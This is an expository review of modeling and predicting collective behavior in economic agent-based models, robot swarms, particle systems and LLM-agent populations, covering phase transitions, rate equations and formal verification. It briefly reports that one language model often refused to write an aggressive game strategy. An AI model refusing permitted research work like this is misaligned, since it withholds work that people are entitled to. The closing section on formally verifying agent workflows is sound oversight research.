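These crises arose without an outside shock or rules designed to produce them. Gualdi and colleagues also tested a remedy that let firms take on more debt whenever unemployment exceeded 10 percent. The crises became milder but more frequent.

Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, argues that modelers should map the phases before they fit a model to data. He contrasts this with loading a model with detailed data about the current economy and running it for a short time, which worked remarkably well for the British economy in the months after the COVID lockdown. Over longer periods, he expects small parameter errors to matter more. A phase diagram can show that a collapse is possible and which changes would bring the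 economy closer to it, though it can't forecast the path of unemployment over the next year.

### Finding the boundaries among many parameters

Testing every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Fourteen parameters with ten values each would require 10¹⁴ simulations. *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Excess Volatility in Firm Networks* (2020) therefore covers only slices of its model's parameter space that its authors believed were representative.

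Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, developed a more systematic search. They change each parameter slightly, record how the simulated economy responds, and calculate which combinations of parameters have the largest effect. They call these combinations *stiff* and those with little effect *sloppy*. They then change the parameters along the stiff combinations and repeat the calculation from the new values. In a 14-parameter version of Mark 0, a researcher would have to change the sloppiest combination about 300 times as much as the stiffest to change the output by the same amount.

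The stiffest directions in Mark 0 pointed toward the nearest phase boundaries. They usually combined several parameters, so a researcher varying one parameter at a time could miss them. The search found all the known patterns of unemployment and some behavior that earlier studies had overlooked. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues could check the search against known results because others had already mapped the model. In an unfamiliar model, there may be more behavior to discover even when a search finds nothing new.

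### Can such a model fit anything?

The main objection to agent-based models is that, with enough adjustable parameters and a free choice of rules, they can reproduce almost any behavior, so a good match with reality proves little. Gualdi and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, but they reply that a phase boundary can persist under rule changes that would alter every individual trajectory.

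They tested this by changing the number of firms, the bankruptcy rules and the way firms respond to interest rates. They also let firms adjust wages, which introduced inflation. These changes could shift the boundary between low and high unemployment, but none removed it.

Other changes had larger effects. When Gualdi and colleagues made firms hire more if their finances were healthy and fire more if they were close to bankruptcy, the abrupt transition became continuous. The region of recurring crises disappeared when households absorbed the debts in fewer than about four out of five bankruptcies. The existence of the main boundary was therefore more robust than its position or whether the transition was abrupt or continuous. A government that wants to avoid a collapse also needs to know where the boundary is, which requires good data about how firms behave.

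Slow changes can also make the map misleading. For interest rates between 2.1 and 3.1 percent, simulated Mark I economies were still collapsing after 50,000 steps, so their unemployment was at intermediate levels, which made the transition look gradual. Even a stable version of Mark 0 needed about 200 steps to settle, or 50 years if a step is three months. Real firms would change their rules in that time, so a real economy may never reach the state on the map.

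### Language models that write their strategies as code

If an agent writes down its rule, modelers can read it instead of guessing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into a program. Developers can read these programs before deploying them and run hundreds together without querying the model again. An earlier study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), used the same idea for a social dilemma. One of its models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often refused to write an aggressive strategy.

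Willis and colleagues used three small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be either collective, putting the group first, or selfish. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
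- In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half of the group gives up one unit each.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back. If everyone harvests heavily in the first round, it is gone for good.

They first mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, the total payoff of Claude's and GPT's strategies fell sharply when the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40 percent, while Gemini's did well even when all were selfish. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture in groups of four. In groups of 64, however, even an entirely collective group scored only halfway between the worst and best possible total payoffs, a failure that a test with four agents would have missed.

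Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others, and who were more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. After about 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended strongly on the size of the groups in which the agents played:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
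| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survive in small groups because some of these groups contain only collective users. Those groups earn a lot, and others copy them. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, but for groups of 64 the chance is about 5 in 10²⁰. Group size also changes the incentives in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Since the copying experiment compared only two group sizes, it can't show whether cooperation declines gradually or collapses at a particular size.

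The agents' rules in these simulations are exact, but the rule for how users copy one another is still a guess. The results changed with how strongly users favored higher payoffs, although larger groups remained more at risk. The choice of models may also matter. Willis and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first, but they left this comparison out of the current version.

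Even with the code, researchers can test a strategy exhaustively only when the game is small. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy on all 5,461 histories it could face in a game with four players and seven rounds. With 64 players and 20 rounds, there are about 2 × 10³⁴ such histories, so simulations can only sample them. Many language-model agents have no such code, so researchers fit simpler models to their measured responses, as a later section describes.

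## Robot swarms whose behavior was calculated in advance

Engineers who build a swarm write the rule each robot follows, so unlike city modelers, they don't have to guess it. They can also test a prediction by running the robots. But a prediction based only on the program leaves out collisions, sensor errors and dropped objects.

### From a program to an equation

In *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues (2001) put two to six small robots with grippers in a round arena 80 centimeters wide. The floor had four holes, each holding a stick too long for one robot to pull out. A robot that found a free stick lifted it halfway and held it for a fixed waiting time. If a second robot arrived in time, it pulled the stick out and both resumed searching. Otherwise the first robot let go and searched elsewhere.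 The experimenters put each stick back after it was pulled out and counted how many the group pulled out per minute, which they called the collaboration rate. The robots sent no messages, so partners met only by chance.

*A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, 2001) turned this program into a *rate equation*, which describes how quickly the number of robots in each state changes. A robot is either searching or holding a stick, and the other steps are short enough to ignore at first.

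They then estimated how often robots switch between these states. A robot moves at 8 centimeters per second and detects objects across a width of 14 centimeters, so it scans 112 square centimeters per second. The arena covers about 5,027 square centimeters. A searching robot therefore finds any particular stick at a rate of *α* = 112/5,027, or about 0.022 per second (once every 45 seconds on average). If another robot is already holding the stick, the searching robot can grip it only from the opposite side. In tests with two real robots, this reduced the rate to 35 percent of *α*.

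Let *N* be the number of robots, *M* the number of sticks, *S* the number of robots searching and *H* = *N* − *S* the number holding a stick. Then

d*S*/d*t* = −*αS*(*M* − *H*) + 0.35*αSH* + *F*.

The first term counts searchers that find a free stick and start to hold it. The second counts holders that a partner releases. *F* counts holders that give up. It equals the rate at which robots took hold of free sticks one waiting time *T* ago, multiplied by the probability that no partner has come since. When *S* is steady, that probability is exp(−0.35*αST*). The model doesn't need a second equation, because every robot that isn't searching is holding a stick.

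This is a mean-field theory, since it assumes that robots and sticks are spread evenly and tracks only average numbers. Solving it takes the same time for five robots as for 5,000.

### How long a robot should wait

Suppose that robots never give up, and that nearly all of them are already holding sticks. A remaining searcher may find one of the *M* − *N* free sticks and get stuck there too, which happens at a rate of *α*(*M* − *N*). It may instead find one of the *N* held sticks and free a partner, at a rate of 0.35*αN*. The number of searchers grows if the second rate is larger, which requires

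*N*/*M* > 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74.

The equation predicts that all work eventually stops when there are fewer than 0.74 robots per stick. Above that ratio, a share 1 − 0.74*M*/*N* of the robots keeps searching, where *M* is the number of sticks and *N* is the number of robots. The transition is continuous because this share grows smoothly from zero as the ratio of robots to sticks, the control parameter, increases.

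Chance changes this result in small groups. If four robots search among four sticks and never give up waiting for help, each will eventually hold a different stick, leaving none free to help. But the equation predicts that about one of the four keeps searching. This state is metastable, and could last very long in a large group but not in a group of four. Accordingly, Ijspeert and colleagues found that very long waits ruined the collaboration rate whenever there were fewer robots than sticks.

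The equation also gives the best waiting time. Robots pull out sticks at a rate of 0.35*αSH*, which is highest when half of them are searching and half are holding. Longer waits reduce the number of searchers. If more than half of the robots would still be searching even when nobody ever gave up, waiting longer always helps. This is the case above 2/1.35, or about 1.48 robots per stick. Below that ratio, the best waiting time is

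*T* = (2 / 0.35*αN*) · ln[(1 − *N*/2*M*) / (1 − 1.35*N*/2*M*)].

For two robots and four sticks, the formula gives a best waiting time of about 16 seconds. In the simulations of Ijspeert and colleagues, the best of the ten waiting times tested was 30 seconds. The formula ignores, among other things, the ten seconds that a robot needs to recognize and grip a stick. It correctly predicts that a best waiting time exists, but estimates its length only roughly.

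The ratio of robots to sticks above which robots should wait patiently depends on how hard it is to help. Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon (2004), in *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, made helping ten times as hard in their model. Even with 20 robots and 16 sticks, the group then did best if robots gave up after a while.

### Predictions from two robots, tested on six

Ijspeert and colleagues used a more detailed model that tracked every robot but not its position. At each step, a random draw determined whether each simulated robot had met a stick, a wall, another robot or nothing. The chance of meeting a particular stick in one 1.15-second step was about 2.6 percent, which is the area within which a robot could detect the stick divided by the area of the arena. The researchers measured every parameter in tests with at most two real robots and adjusted none to fit the group's results.

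Ijspeert and colleagues compared this model with Webots, a simulator that computes each robot's path and sensor readings, and with 20 runs of real robots, each lasting about 20 minutes until the batteries ran down. Almost all the real collaboration rates were within one standard deviation of the simulated averages, and none was more than two away. The model and Webots both reproduced the effect of the waiting time. This is strong evidence that tests of one or two robots can predict the typical output of six, although they noted that they had too few runs for proper statistical tests.

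The dice model could also help find better programs. With two robots and four sticks, it predicted that the pair would do better if one waited 500 seconds and the other 5, so that the first specialized in holding sticks and the second in helping. The gain was about 50 percent in simulation and 45 percent in a single run with real robots.

Martinoli and colleagues later found that real robots pulled slightly fewer sticks than simulated ones. A noisy sensor in the arm sometimes made a robot act as if a partner had arrived, and it dropped the stick. Real grippers could also get tangled, while simulated ones passed through each other. The researchers had noticed these faults but never measured how often they occurred.

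Martinoli and colleagues also checked the averaged equations against the dice model. The two disagreed for very small groups, as expected, and agreed well for 8 to 24 robots with 16 sticks. But they disagreed again with 200 to 600 robots and 400 sticks, so averaged equations do not always become more accurate as the group grows. Martinoli and colleagues suspected that averaging fails when the robots' states depend on one another in nonlinear ways, but they could not say how large such errors would be in general.

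### Messages and crowds

The dice model needed adjustment once the robots could call for help. In another set of simulations, a robot holding a stick sent out a signal in a cone, and searching robots that detected it drove toward it. This nearly doubled the collaboration rate of the smallest groups. It also drew robots together, so areas alone no longer determined the chance of meeting one. Ijspeert and colleagues had to raise the chance of helping by 80 percent and the chance of running into another robot by 30 percent to match the Webots results. The match was not a prediction, because they chose these two numbers after seeing the group's behavior.

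*Interference*, the time robots lose avoiding one another, is easier to model when the arena is fairly empty. Lerman and colleagues added a third state for robots avoiding a collision. In the extended equations, each additional robot at first raises the others' output, because partners arrive sooner. In larger groups, output per robot levels off and then falls.

Crowded arenas were harder to model. The dice model of 2001 predicted that the collaboration rate would peak at 11 robots and fall to zero at 13, when the areas in which robots detect one another would fill the arena. Ijspeert and colleagues doubted that the rate would fall to zero but could not test this with only six robots. When Martinoli and colleagues simulated up to 20 robots in Webots, the robots kept pulling sticks. They formed clusters in which their detection areas overlapped, which left room around some sticks. A revised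 model, which limited the total area assigned to robots, erred in the other direction by predicting that output would keep rising.

Both versions had matched smaller groups well, so those comparisons did not reveal the problem. In principle, the equations can include the robots' positions. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* (2006) replaces the number of robots in each state with a density at every point in space, which makes the equations much harder to solve.

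### How bees break a tie

A swarm that has to agree on one option can also fail by splitting evenly and staying split. Honeybees face this problem when a swarm leaves its hive. Scouts look for nest sites and advertise them with a *waggle dance*, which recruits other bees. Scouts for one site also give *stop signals* to scouts for another, which makes those scouts stop dancing. Biologists call this *cross-inhibition*.

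Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, used equations based on these bees to program artificial agents. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of the swarm committed to two equally good options, and *U* the share that is uncommitted. Uncommitted agents discover each option at rate *g*, and committed ones recruit them at rate *r*. Committed agents quit on their own at rate *q*, or become uncommitted after meeting a rival, at rate *s*. This gives

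d*A*/d*t* = *gU* − *qA* + *rAU* − *sAB*,

and the same equation for *B* with the two letters exchanged. Subtracting one from the other leaves

d(*A* − *B*)/d*t* = (*rU* − *q*)(*A* − *B*).

A small lead therefore grows only if *rU* is greater than *q*, which means that the leading side recruits faster than its members quit. Cross-inhibition has no direct effect on the lead, because each side loses the same number of agents to it. But it increases the supply of uncommitted agents, and the side that is ahead recruits more of them. If *r* is greater than *q*, the tie becomes unstable when *s* exceeds

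*s*_c = 4*gqr* / (*r* − *q*)²,

and the lead then settles at

|*A* − *B*| = (1 − *q*/*r*) √(1 − *s*_c/*s*).

The change from deadlock to decision is continuous, as in the polling model. In one design, Reina and colleagues set *g* and *r* equal to an option's quality *v*, and *q* equal to 1/*v*. For two options of quality 2, the threshold *s*_c is about 3.6. The swarm stays split at *s* = 3, but at *s* = 10 about 68 percent of the robots commit to one option and 7 percent to the other, with the rest uncommitted. For two options of quality 5, the threshold is 0.87. A swarm with *s* = 2 would thus choose between two good options but remain undecided between two poor ones, which leaves it time to find a better one.

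*A Realization Theory for Bio-inspired Collective Decision-Making* (2015) shows in a related model that, if one option is better, raising cross-inhibition far enough creates a second stable state in which the swarm agrees on the worse option.

### Designing a swarm backward from its equations

Reina and colleagues started with the group behavior they wanted and worked back to the individual rule. This is simple if all agents follow the same rule, because the probability of acting at each update is the desired rate multiplied by the time between updates. For example, if an agent should recruit at a rate of 2 per second and updates every 0.02 seconds, it recruits with probability 0.04 at each update when it meets an uncommitted agent.

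In the first example, the designers wanted the swarm to pick the better option whenever the qualities differed by more than 15 percent. They removed quitting and made discovery and recruitment proportional to quality, with constants *k* and *h*. In the equations, agreement on the worse option is then unstable if *k* is greater than *h* × 0.85/0.15. With *h* = 0.1, *k* had to be above 0.57, so they set it to 0.6. In simulations, the swarm chose correctly at least 90 percent of the time for differences above 15 percent, except in groups of only ten agents. These small groups chose wrongly by chance more often, an effect that the averaged equations leave out.

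Another example had 500 agents moving between two sites and a home area. Agents at different sites can't meet, which breaks the assumption that all agents mix. Reina and colleagues therefore changed the agents' program so that they interacted only at home and returned there at random times, which made about a tenth of the swarm available at any moment. The simulations then matched the equations closely. This shows that the conversion from rates to probabilities works for these agents, but they were points that could not collide, so it doesn't show that the conversion would work for physical robots.

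### Fifty robots on colored tiles

The *Kilobot* is a robot about 3 centimeters wide that slides on vibrating legs and exchanges infrared messages with its neighbors. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests with 50 Kilobots that had to choose between red and blue on a tiled floor. In their program, adapted from earlier work by Gabriele Valentini and colleagues, each robot alternates between estimating the quality of its current option and broadcasting its choice for a time proportional to that estimate. The swarm can therefore pick the better option even though single estimates are very noisy.

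Zakir and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to respond to a neighbor's opinion. With direct switching, a robot copies the opinion of one random neighbor. With cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes uncommitted, and only an uncommitted robot adopts what it hears. In a fraction *η* of updates, the robot got its information from a source other than an ordinary neighbor. In the equations this source could be a stubborn robot or a tampered message, and in the experiments it was the color of the floor under the robot.

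Direct switching does not enlarge a lead, for the same reason that polling a single agent does not. If the options are equally good, copying moves as many robots from A to B as from B to A, and any unbiased outside information pulls a large swarm toward a tie. Cross-inhibition can resist this pull. If robots treat outside information like a neighbor's message, then *g* and *q* are both *η*/2, while *r* and *s* are both 1 − *η*. By the threshold formula above, the swarm can then no longer agree once *η* exceeds 0.4. Zakir and colleagues report the same limit of about 0.4 for this version of the rule. If outside information makes a robot switch sides at once, the limit falls to about 0.17.

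The simplest equations matched only the general shape of the simulation results. Zakir and colleagues then wrote equations that included the time robots spent estimating and broadcasting, and these agreed closely with the simulations. Their 24 experiments with physical Kilobots, run under selected conditions, followed the predicted trends. When the predicted majority was nearly unanimous, the swarm fell slightly short of it, probably because some robots got stuck at the walls.

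Cross-inhibition was usually faster, but it sometimes led the swarm to agree on the worse option. A moderate amount of outside information can prevent this because it removes the stable state for the worse option but keeps the one for the better option. Larger swarms also made this mistake less often. Both findings come from models, and the analysis of swarm size deliberately left out physical interference, which the stick-pulling work suggests could matter in a dense group.

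### When a shorter range works better

In a changing environment, a swarm must also be able to abandon an agreement it has reached. Talamali, Saha and Marshall (2021) found in *When less is more* that robots adapted better to change when they could communicate only over a short distance. This was surprising because people commonly assume that more links always help information spread.

In an article for The Next Web (2021), the team explained that a population can keep an outdated belief when news of a better option reaches everyone at once, but can switch when individuals pass the news on one by one. One plausible reason is that a robot that has found the better option but has a long communication range hears mostly from the existing majority, and switches back before it can persuade others. With a short range, a few such robots can form a local majority that then grows.

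The communication range is thus a control parameter that can't appear in equations that assume perfect mixing. Forcing agents to mix, as Reina and colleagues did, makes a swarm easier to predict, but it could also make the swarm slower to correct itself. (For another kind of robot swarm, mathematicians have proved that the robots cluster beyond a threshold, as the next section explains.)

### A thousand robots and their rare failures

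In 2014 Radhika Nagpal's group at Harvard had 1,024 Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes that a user supplied as pictures. Four robots marked the starting point. The others crept around the edge of the crowd toward it, worked out their positions from their distances to at least three neighbors, and stopped once they were inside the shape. The group proved that this procedure forms the right shape if the shape and the robots' behavior meet certain conditions.

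The physical robots did not always meet those conditions. Motors failed, messages got lost, and robots pushed others out of place. A pushed robot kept broadcasting its old position, so its neighbors miscalculated their own. A single immobile robot could block every robot behind it. Although such failures are rare for any one robot, a large swarm will almost certainly have some. If each robot had a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a run, a group of ten would have at least one failure in about 1 percent of runs, and a group of 1,024 in 64 percent.

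Nagpal's group therefore made the robots check one another. A robot can't sense that its own motor has failed, but it can detect that its distance to a neighbor isn't changing as it should. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. A robot that someone has pushed can recalculate its position. With these additions, the full swarm completed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, without human intervention.

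Idealized models of the swarm still failed to predict two effects. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Moving robots also knocked into the waiting crowd and left sharp corners, which caused more collisions and made the edge increasingly ragged. In the Harvard press release *Autonomous robots* (2014), Nagpal said that simulating a large swarm "can only go so far", because physical contact and differences between real robots affect the result.

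The finished shapes were recognizable but slightly warped because small errors in position added up. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together in quite different patterns. The program and its safeguards made the overall shape predictable without determining where each robot would end up.

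## Proofs that hold for any group size, and their limits

The rate equations for the stick-pulling robots predicted what a group would do on average, but a single run could end differently. A proof can set an upper limit on how often that happens or show that it never does. The flocking theorems did this for agents without noise, and mathematicians have also proved limits for some agents that act partly at random.

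### Particles that gather

*A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Cannon, Daymude and colleagues, 2016) presents a rule for individual particles that gathers the group into a compact cluster. The particles sit on the points of a triangular grid, where each point has six neighbors. They start as one connected group, and each can detect only the particles close to it.

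At each step, a randomly chosen particle picks one of the six points around it at random. If that point is empty, the particle compares its current number of neighbors, *k*, with the number it would have there, *k*′. It moves with probability *λ*^(*k*′ − *k*), or with certainty if this is more than 1. The control parameter *λ* sets how strongly particles favor having neighbors. At *λ* = 4, a particle that would lose one neighbor by moving does so only a quarter of the time. The rule also forbids moves that would split the group or open a hole in it, which a particle can check locally.

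This rule makes it possible to calculate how often each arrangement occurs in the long run. Take two arrangements that differ by one move, where the second has one more pair of neighboring particles. The move from the first to the second always succeeds, and the reverse move succeeds with probability 1/*λ*. Traffic between them balances if the second arrangement is *λ* times as likely as the first. The same holds for every such pair, so the long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to *λ*^*E*, where *E* is its number of neighboring pairs. In an arrangement of *n* particles without holes,

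*E* = 3*n* − *p* − 3,

where *p* is the perimeter. The probability is therefore also proportional to *λ*^(−*p*). Each particle only counts neighbors, but the result depends on the perimeter of the whole group, which serves as the order parameter.

A *λ* above 1 isn't always enough to make the particles gather. For example, three connected particles can form two triangles and nine lines or bends. Each triangle is *λ* times as likely as each line or bend, but there are so many more lines and bends that at *λ* = 2 the group forms a triangle only 4/13 of the time, or about 31 percent.

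In a large group, the number of arrangements with perimeter *p* grows at most roughly as (2 + √2)^*p*, while the probability of each shrinks as *λ*^(−*p*). If *λ* is greater than 2 + √2, or about 3.41, the probability shrinks faster than the number of arrangements grows. Cannon and colleagues proved that the perimeter is then almost certainly within a constant factor of the smallest possible. They also proved that when *λ* is below about 2.17, the group almost certainly stays spread out, with a perimeter at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible. The 2.17 figure comes from an earlier computer count of the roughly 2.4 × 10³³ ways to arrange 50 particles without holes.

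Nobody has proved what happens between 2.17 and 3.41. Cannon and colleagues conjecture that a single threshold lies in this range, but their counting method could raise the lower limit to at most about 2.27.

The guarantee is also fairly weak. At *λ* = 4, it limits the perimeter to at most about 8.8 times the minimum. Groups of fewer than about 200 particles can't have a perimeter that long, so for them the theorem rules nothing out. In a simulation at *λ* = 4, however, 100 particles gathered well within five million steps. Guaranteeing a perimeter of at most twice the minimum requires *λ* to be above 11.7, and at high values the particles take very long to gather. The theorem describes the long run and sets no limit on how long that takes. In simulations, doubling the number of particles made gathering take about ten times as long.

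### Magnets instead of programs

Li, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes*, tested the idea on robots with no computer. These robots can't count the neighbors they would have after a move, so the researchers simplified the rule to use only current neighbors. A particle with *k* neighbors moves to an empty point with probability *λ*^(−*k*), and the group may break apart. The long-run probabilities are still proportional to *λ*^*E*, but the proved ranges are much further apart. Large groups gather when *λ* is above 5.66 and stay dispersed when it is between 0.98 and 1.02.

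Each robot moved on vibrating bristles and carried loose magnets around its edge. Stronger magnets made it harder for a robot to leave its neighbors, so magnet strength corresponded to *λ*. Thirty robots stayed scattered when their magnets were weak and gathered when they were strong. The size of the largest cluster rose steeply with magnet strength, then leveled off. Li and colleagues call the rise abrupt, but with 30 robots a true jump would be hard to tell from a steep continuous change.

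The robots did not meet the theorem's assumptions. They drove in rough circles at different speeds, so their moves were not reversible in the way the proof requires. Even so, simulated robots lost neighbors at close to the rates the rule prescribes. The prediction for the cluster's shape was less accurate. In simulations of 400 robots with strong magnets, the perimeter of the largest cluster grew as its size to the power 0.66, instead of the predicted 0.5.

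Li and colleagues add that the proof still holds with some error in the individual rule. The chance of leaving *k* neighbors only has to stay between two fixed multiples of *λ*^(−*k*). Any theorem about agents whose rules researchers have to measure would need to allow for similar error.

Proving that a group will gather also doesn't prove that it will do anything useful. Robots with strong magnets pushed a box a median of 7.9 centimeters in 12 minutes, compared with 0.9 centimeters for those with weak magnets. But in 24 of 100 simulations with strong magnets, the robots formed a cluster that never touched the box.

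### Checking a few robots to learn about all swarms

*Model checking* provides guarantees by having a program explore every state a system can reach and test whether a given property holds in every possible run. This usually works only for a fixed number of agents, and the number of states grows very quickly as agents are added. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) looked for a *cutoff*, a group size beyond which adding agents never changes whether the property holds. Checking a group of that size therefore settles the question for every larger group.

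Their example was the *alpha algorithm*, which is meant to keep robots together. The robots start on one square of a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges connect, and each picks a direction. A robot is in contact when enough others are within one square of it, and while in contact it keeps going straight. If it loses contact, it turns around, and once it is back in contact it makes a random quarter turn. Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked whether every robot is certain to keep regaining contact, however long the swarm runs.

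The property holds for two robots but fails for three. Suppose two go east and one goes west. The two stay in contact and continue east. The third loses contact, turns around and follows them at the same speed, two squares behind, forever. Because the cutoff is three, the property also fails for every larger swarm. The reason is easy to see in this case, since any additional robots could go east with the first two.

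The program has to establish this without such insight. It tracks one or two robots individually and, for all the others, records only which states at least one of them is in. Each robot has finitely many states, so the number of possible records is finite no matter how many robots there are. This simplified swarm can do everything a real swarm can and may be able to do more, so any property that holds for it holds for all swarms. If the property fails for the simplified swarm, the program looks for a cutoff, a group size at which real robots can reproduce everything the simplified swarm does. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. A direct check of seven robots ran out of time.

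The method needs identical robots with finitely many states, a finite environment, and a complete list of the ways robots can interact. Even then, a cutoff may not exist, and the search may never end. Robots on the grid could also occupy the same square, so the result does not cover robots that must avoid collisions.

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, published the same year, Kouvaros and Lomuscio obtained a stronger guarantee by considering one property at a time. They looked for a group size beyond which adding agents no longer changes whether the property holds. For the swarms they considered, such a size always exists, and their procedure always finds one. For another gathering rule, the *beta algorithm*, that size was 16. A swarm of 16 robots is not certain to form a permanent cluster, so no larger swarm is either.

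This works because a robot's rule is allowed to depend on which actions its neighbors take, but not on how many neighbors take each one. That restriction excludes rules such as "join the majority of whoever is nearby." *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, treats consensus rules separately and gives a procedure for checking them in swarms of any size.

These answers also ignore probability. If each robot in the alpha algorithm is equally likely to start in any of the four directions, two of three robots will head one way and the third the opposite way about 19 percent of the time. Ten robots will split nine against one like this about once in 26,000 runs. The model checker reports a failure in both cases. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the approach to swarms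 whose members act at random. Their procedure is only partial because the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

### Why no method works for every rule

*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary system of *n* processes, each with finitely many states, and decide whether a property holds for every *n*. Later researchers proved the same for identical processes arranged in a ring.

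No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether groups of all sizes are safe, because a large group can act as a computer. Each agent can store one cell of the computer's memory and pass messages to its neighbors, so *n* agents can imitate a computer with *n* memory cells. The rules can put the group into a forbidden state if the computer's program ever stops. A program that stops uses finite memory, so a large enough group will reach the forbidden state, but no group will if the program never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether all group sizes are safe could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Franco and Gershenson found the same obstacle for a single agent with unlimited memory. Here each agent's memory is small, and the unlimited memory comes from the unlimited number of agents.

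The result shows that no single method can give the right answer for every possible rule. We can still prove that some rules are safe, as the compression theorem shows, and we can always check a group of fixed size given enough time.

The theorem does rule out a general recipe for extrapolating from small groups to large ones. Suppose a formula gave, for any individual rule, the group size we would have to test up to before we could trust all larger groups. We could then settle every case by testing groups up to that size, which contradicts the theorem. So under some rules, every group behaves well up to some enormous size and then fails, and no formula can bound that size for all rules.

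Small differences between rules can decide whether a general method exists. When processes in a ring take turns by passing a token that carries no information, checking a few small rings is enough to determine whether a property holds for rings of every size. The problem becomes undecidable if the token carries a single bit. A survey by Javier Esparza covers crowds of processes that run the same program and have no identities. Such processes can't serve as the ordered cells of a memory, and for many kinds of crowd an algorithm can decide whether any process ever reaches an unsafe state.

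### Systems that have to be run

Predicting a single trajectory can also be hard, even when the starting state is known exactly. A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells that all follow the same rule and change at the same time. In *rule 110*, each cell is 0 or 1. A 1 between two other 1s becomes 0. Any other cell becomes 1 if the cell on its right is 1, and otherwise stays the same. With a suitable starting row, this rule can carry out any computation, so some questions about the distant future of an unlimited row are undecidable.

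The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps. He suggested that irreducibility is why we seem unable to model and understand complex systems. Irreducibility rules out a fast method for predicting every detail from every starting state. We can still predict the system by simulating it, and a faster method might still predict its behavior in less detail.

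Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, showed that we can sometimes predict a system's large-scale behavior without simulating every cell. They *coarse-grained* cellular automata, replacing each block of cells with a single cell that keeps only part of the block's information, and then looked for a new rule that the coarse cells follow. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original system and then coarse-graining the outcome.

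Rule 90, a simpler automaton, shows how this can work. In it, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. If we keep only every second cell and look at the row only after every second step, the remaining cells follow rule 90 exactly, because the contributions of the cells in between cancel. Repeating this ten times gives a shortcut of 1,024 steps, in which a cell's new state depends only on the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

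Rule 90 is reducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse descriptions of automata that were thought to be irreducible, including rule 110. The coarse version of rule 110 is much simpler and predictable. The majority margin in the polling example is also a coarse description, but an approximate one.

Israeli and Goldenfeld did not show that every system has a useful coarse description, and a coarse description may leave out the fact that matters. For example, someone can use the margin between two opinions to predict how a group will divide, but probably not to predict whether any agent will ever delete a particular file.

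### Proofs about language-model agents

Language-model agents break most of the assumptions behind these proofs. Their states are finite in principle, but a model that reads up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10^469,000 possible inputs, too many for any program to list. Their individual rules change when a company updates the model or when an agent writes itself new notes. Their interactions are not known in advance, since an agent with access to files or the web can find ways the designer did not plan to reach other agents. Esparza's crowds are easier to check because their members are anonymous, a restriction that does not hold for agents that have names and can address one another.

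Recent attempts mostly avoid the problem by proving properties of the software around the models. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes one such system, AgentVerify, which represents the agents' coordination software as a finite-state machine and treats the language model as an *oracle* that may return any permitted answer at any time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar tool, AgentProof, which checks safety policies against a graph of the agents' workflow.

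A guarantee of this kind holds however badly the model behaves. If the software blocks every payment a person has not approved, a model checker can prove that no unapproved payment goes through. But the method can't show that agents won't do something the software allows, because it assumes nothing about how likely each answer is. For the same reason, it can't predict a majority or a tipping point. A proof about one workflow also doesn't automatically cover a workflow with more agents.

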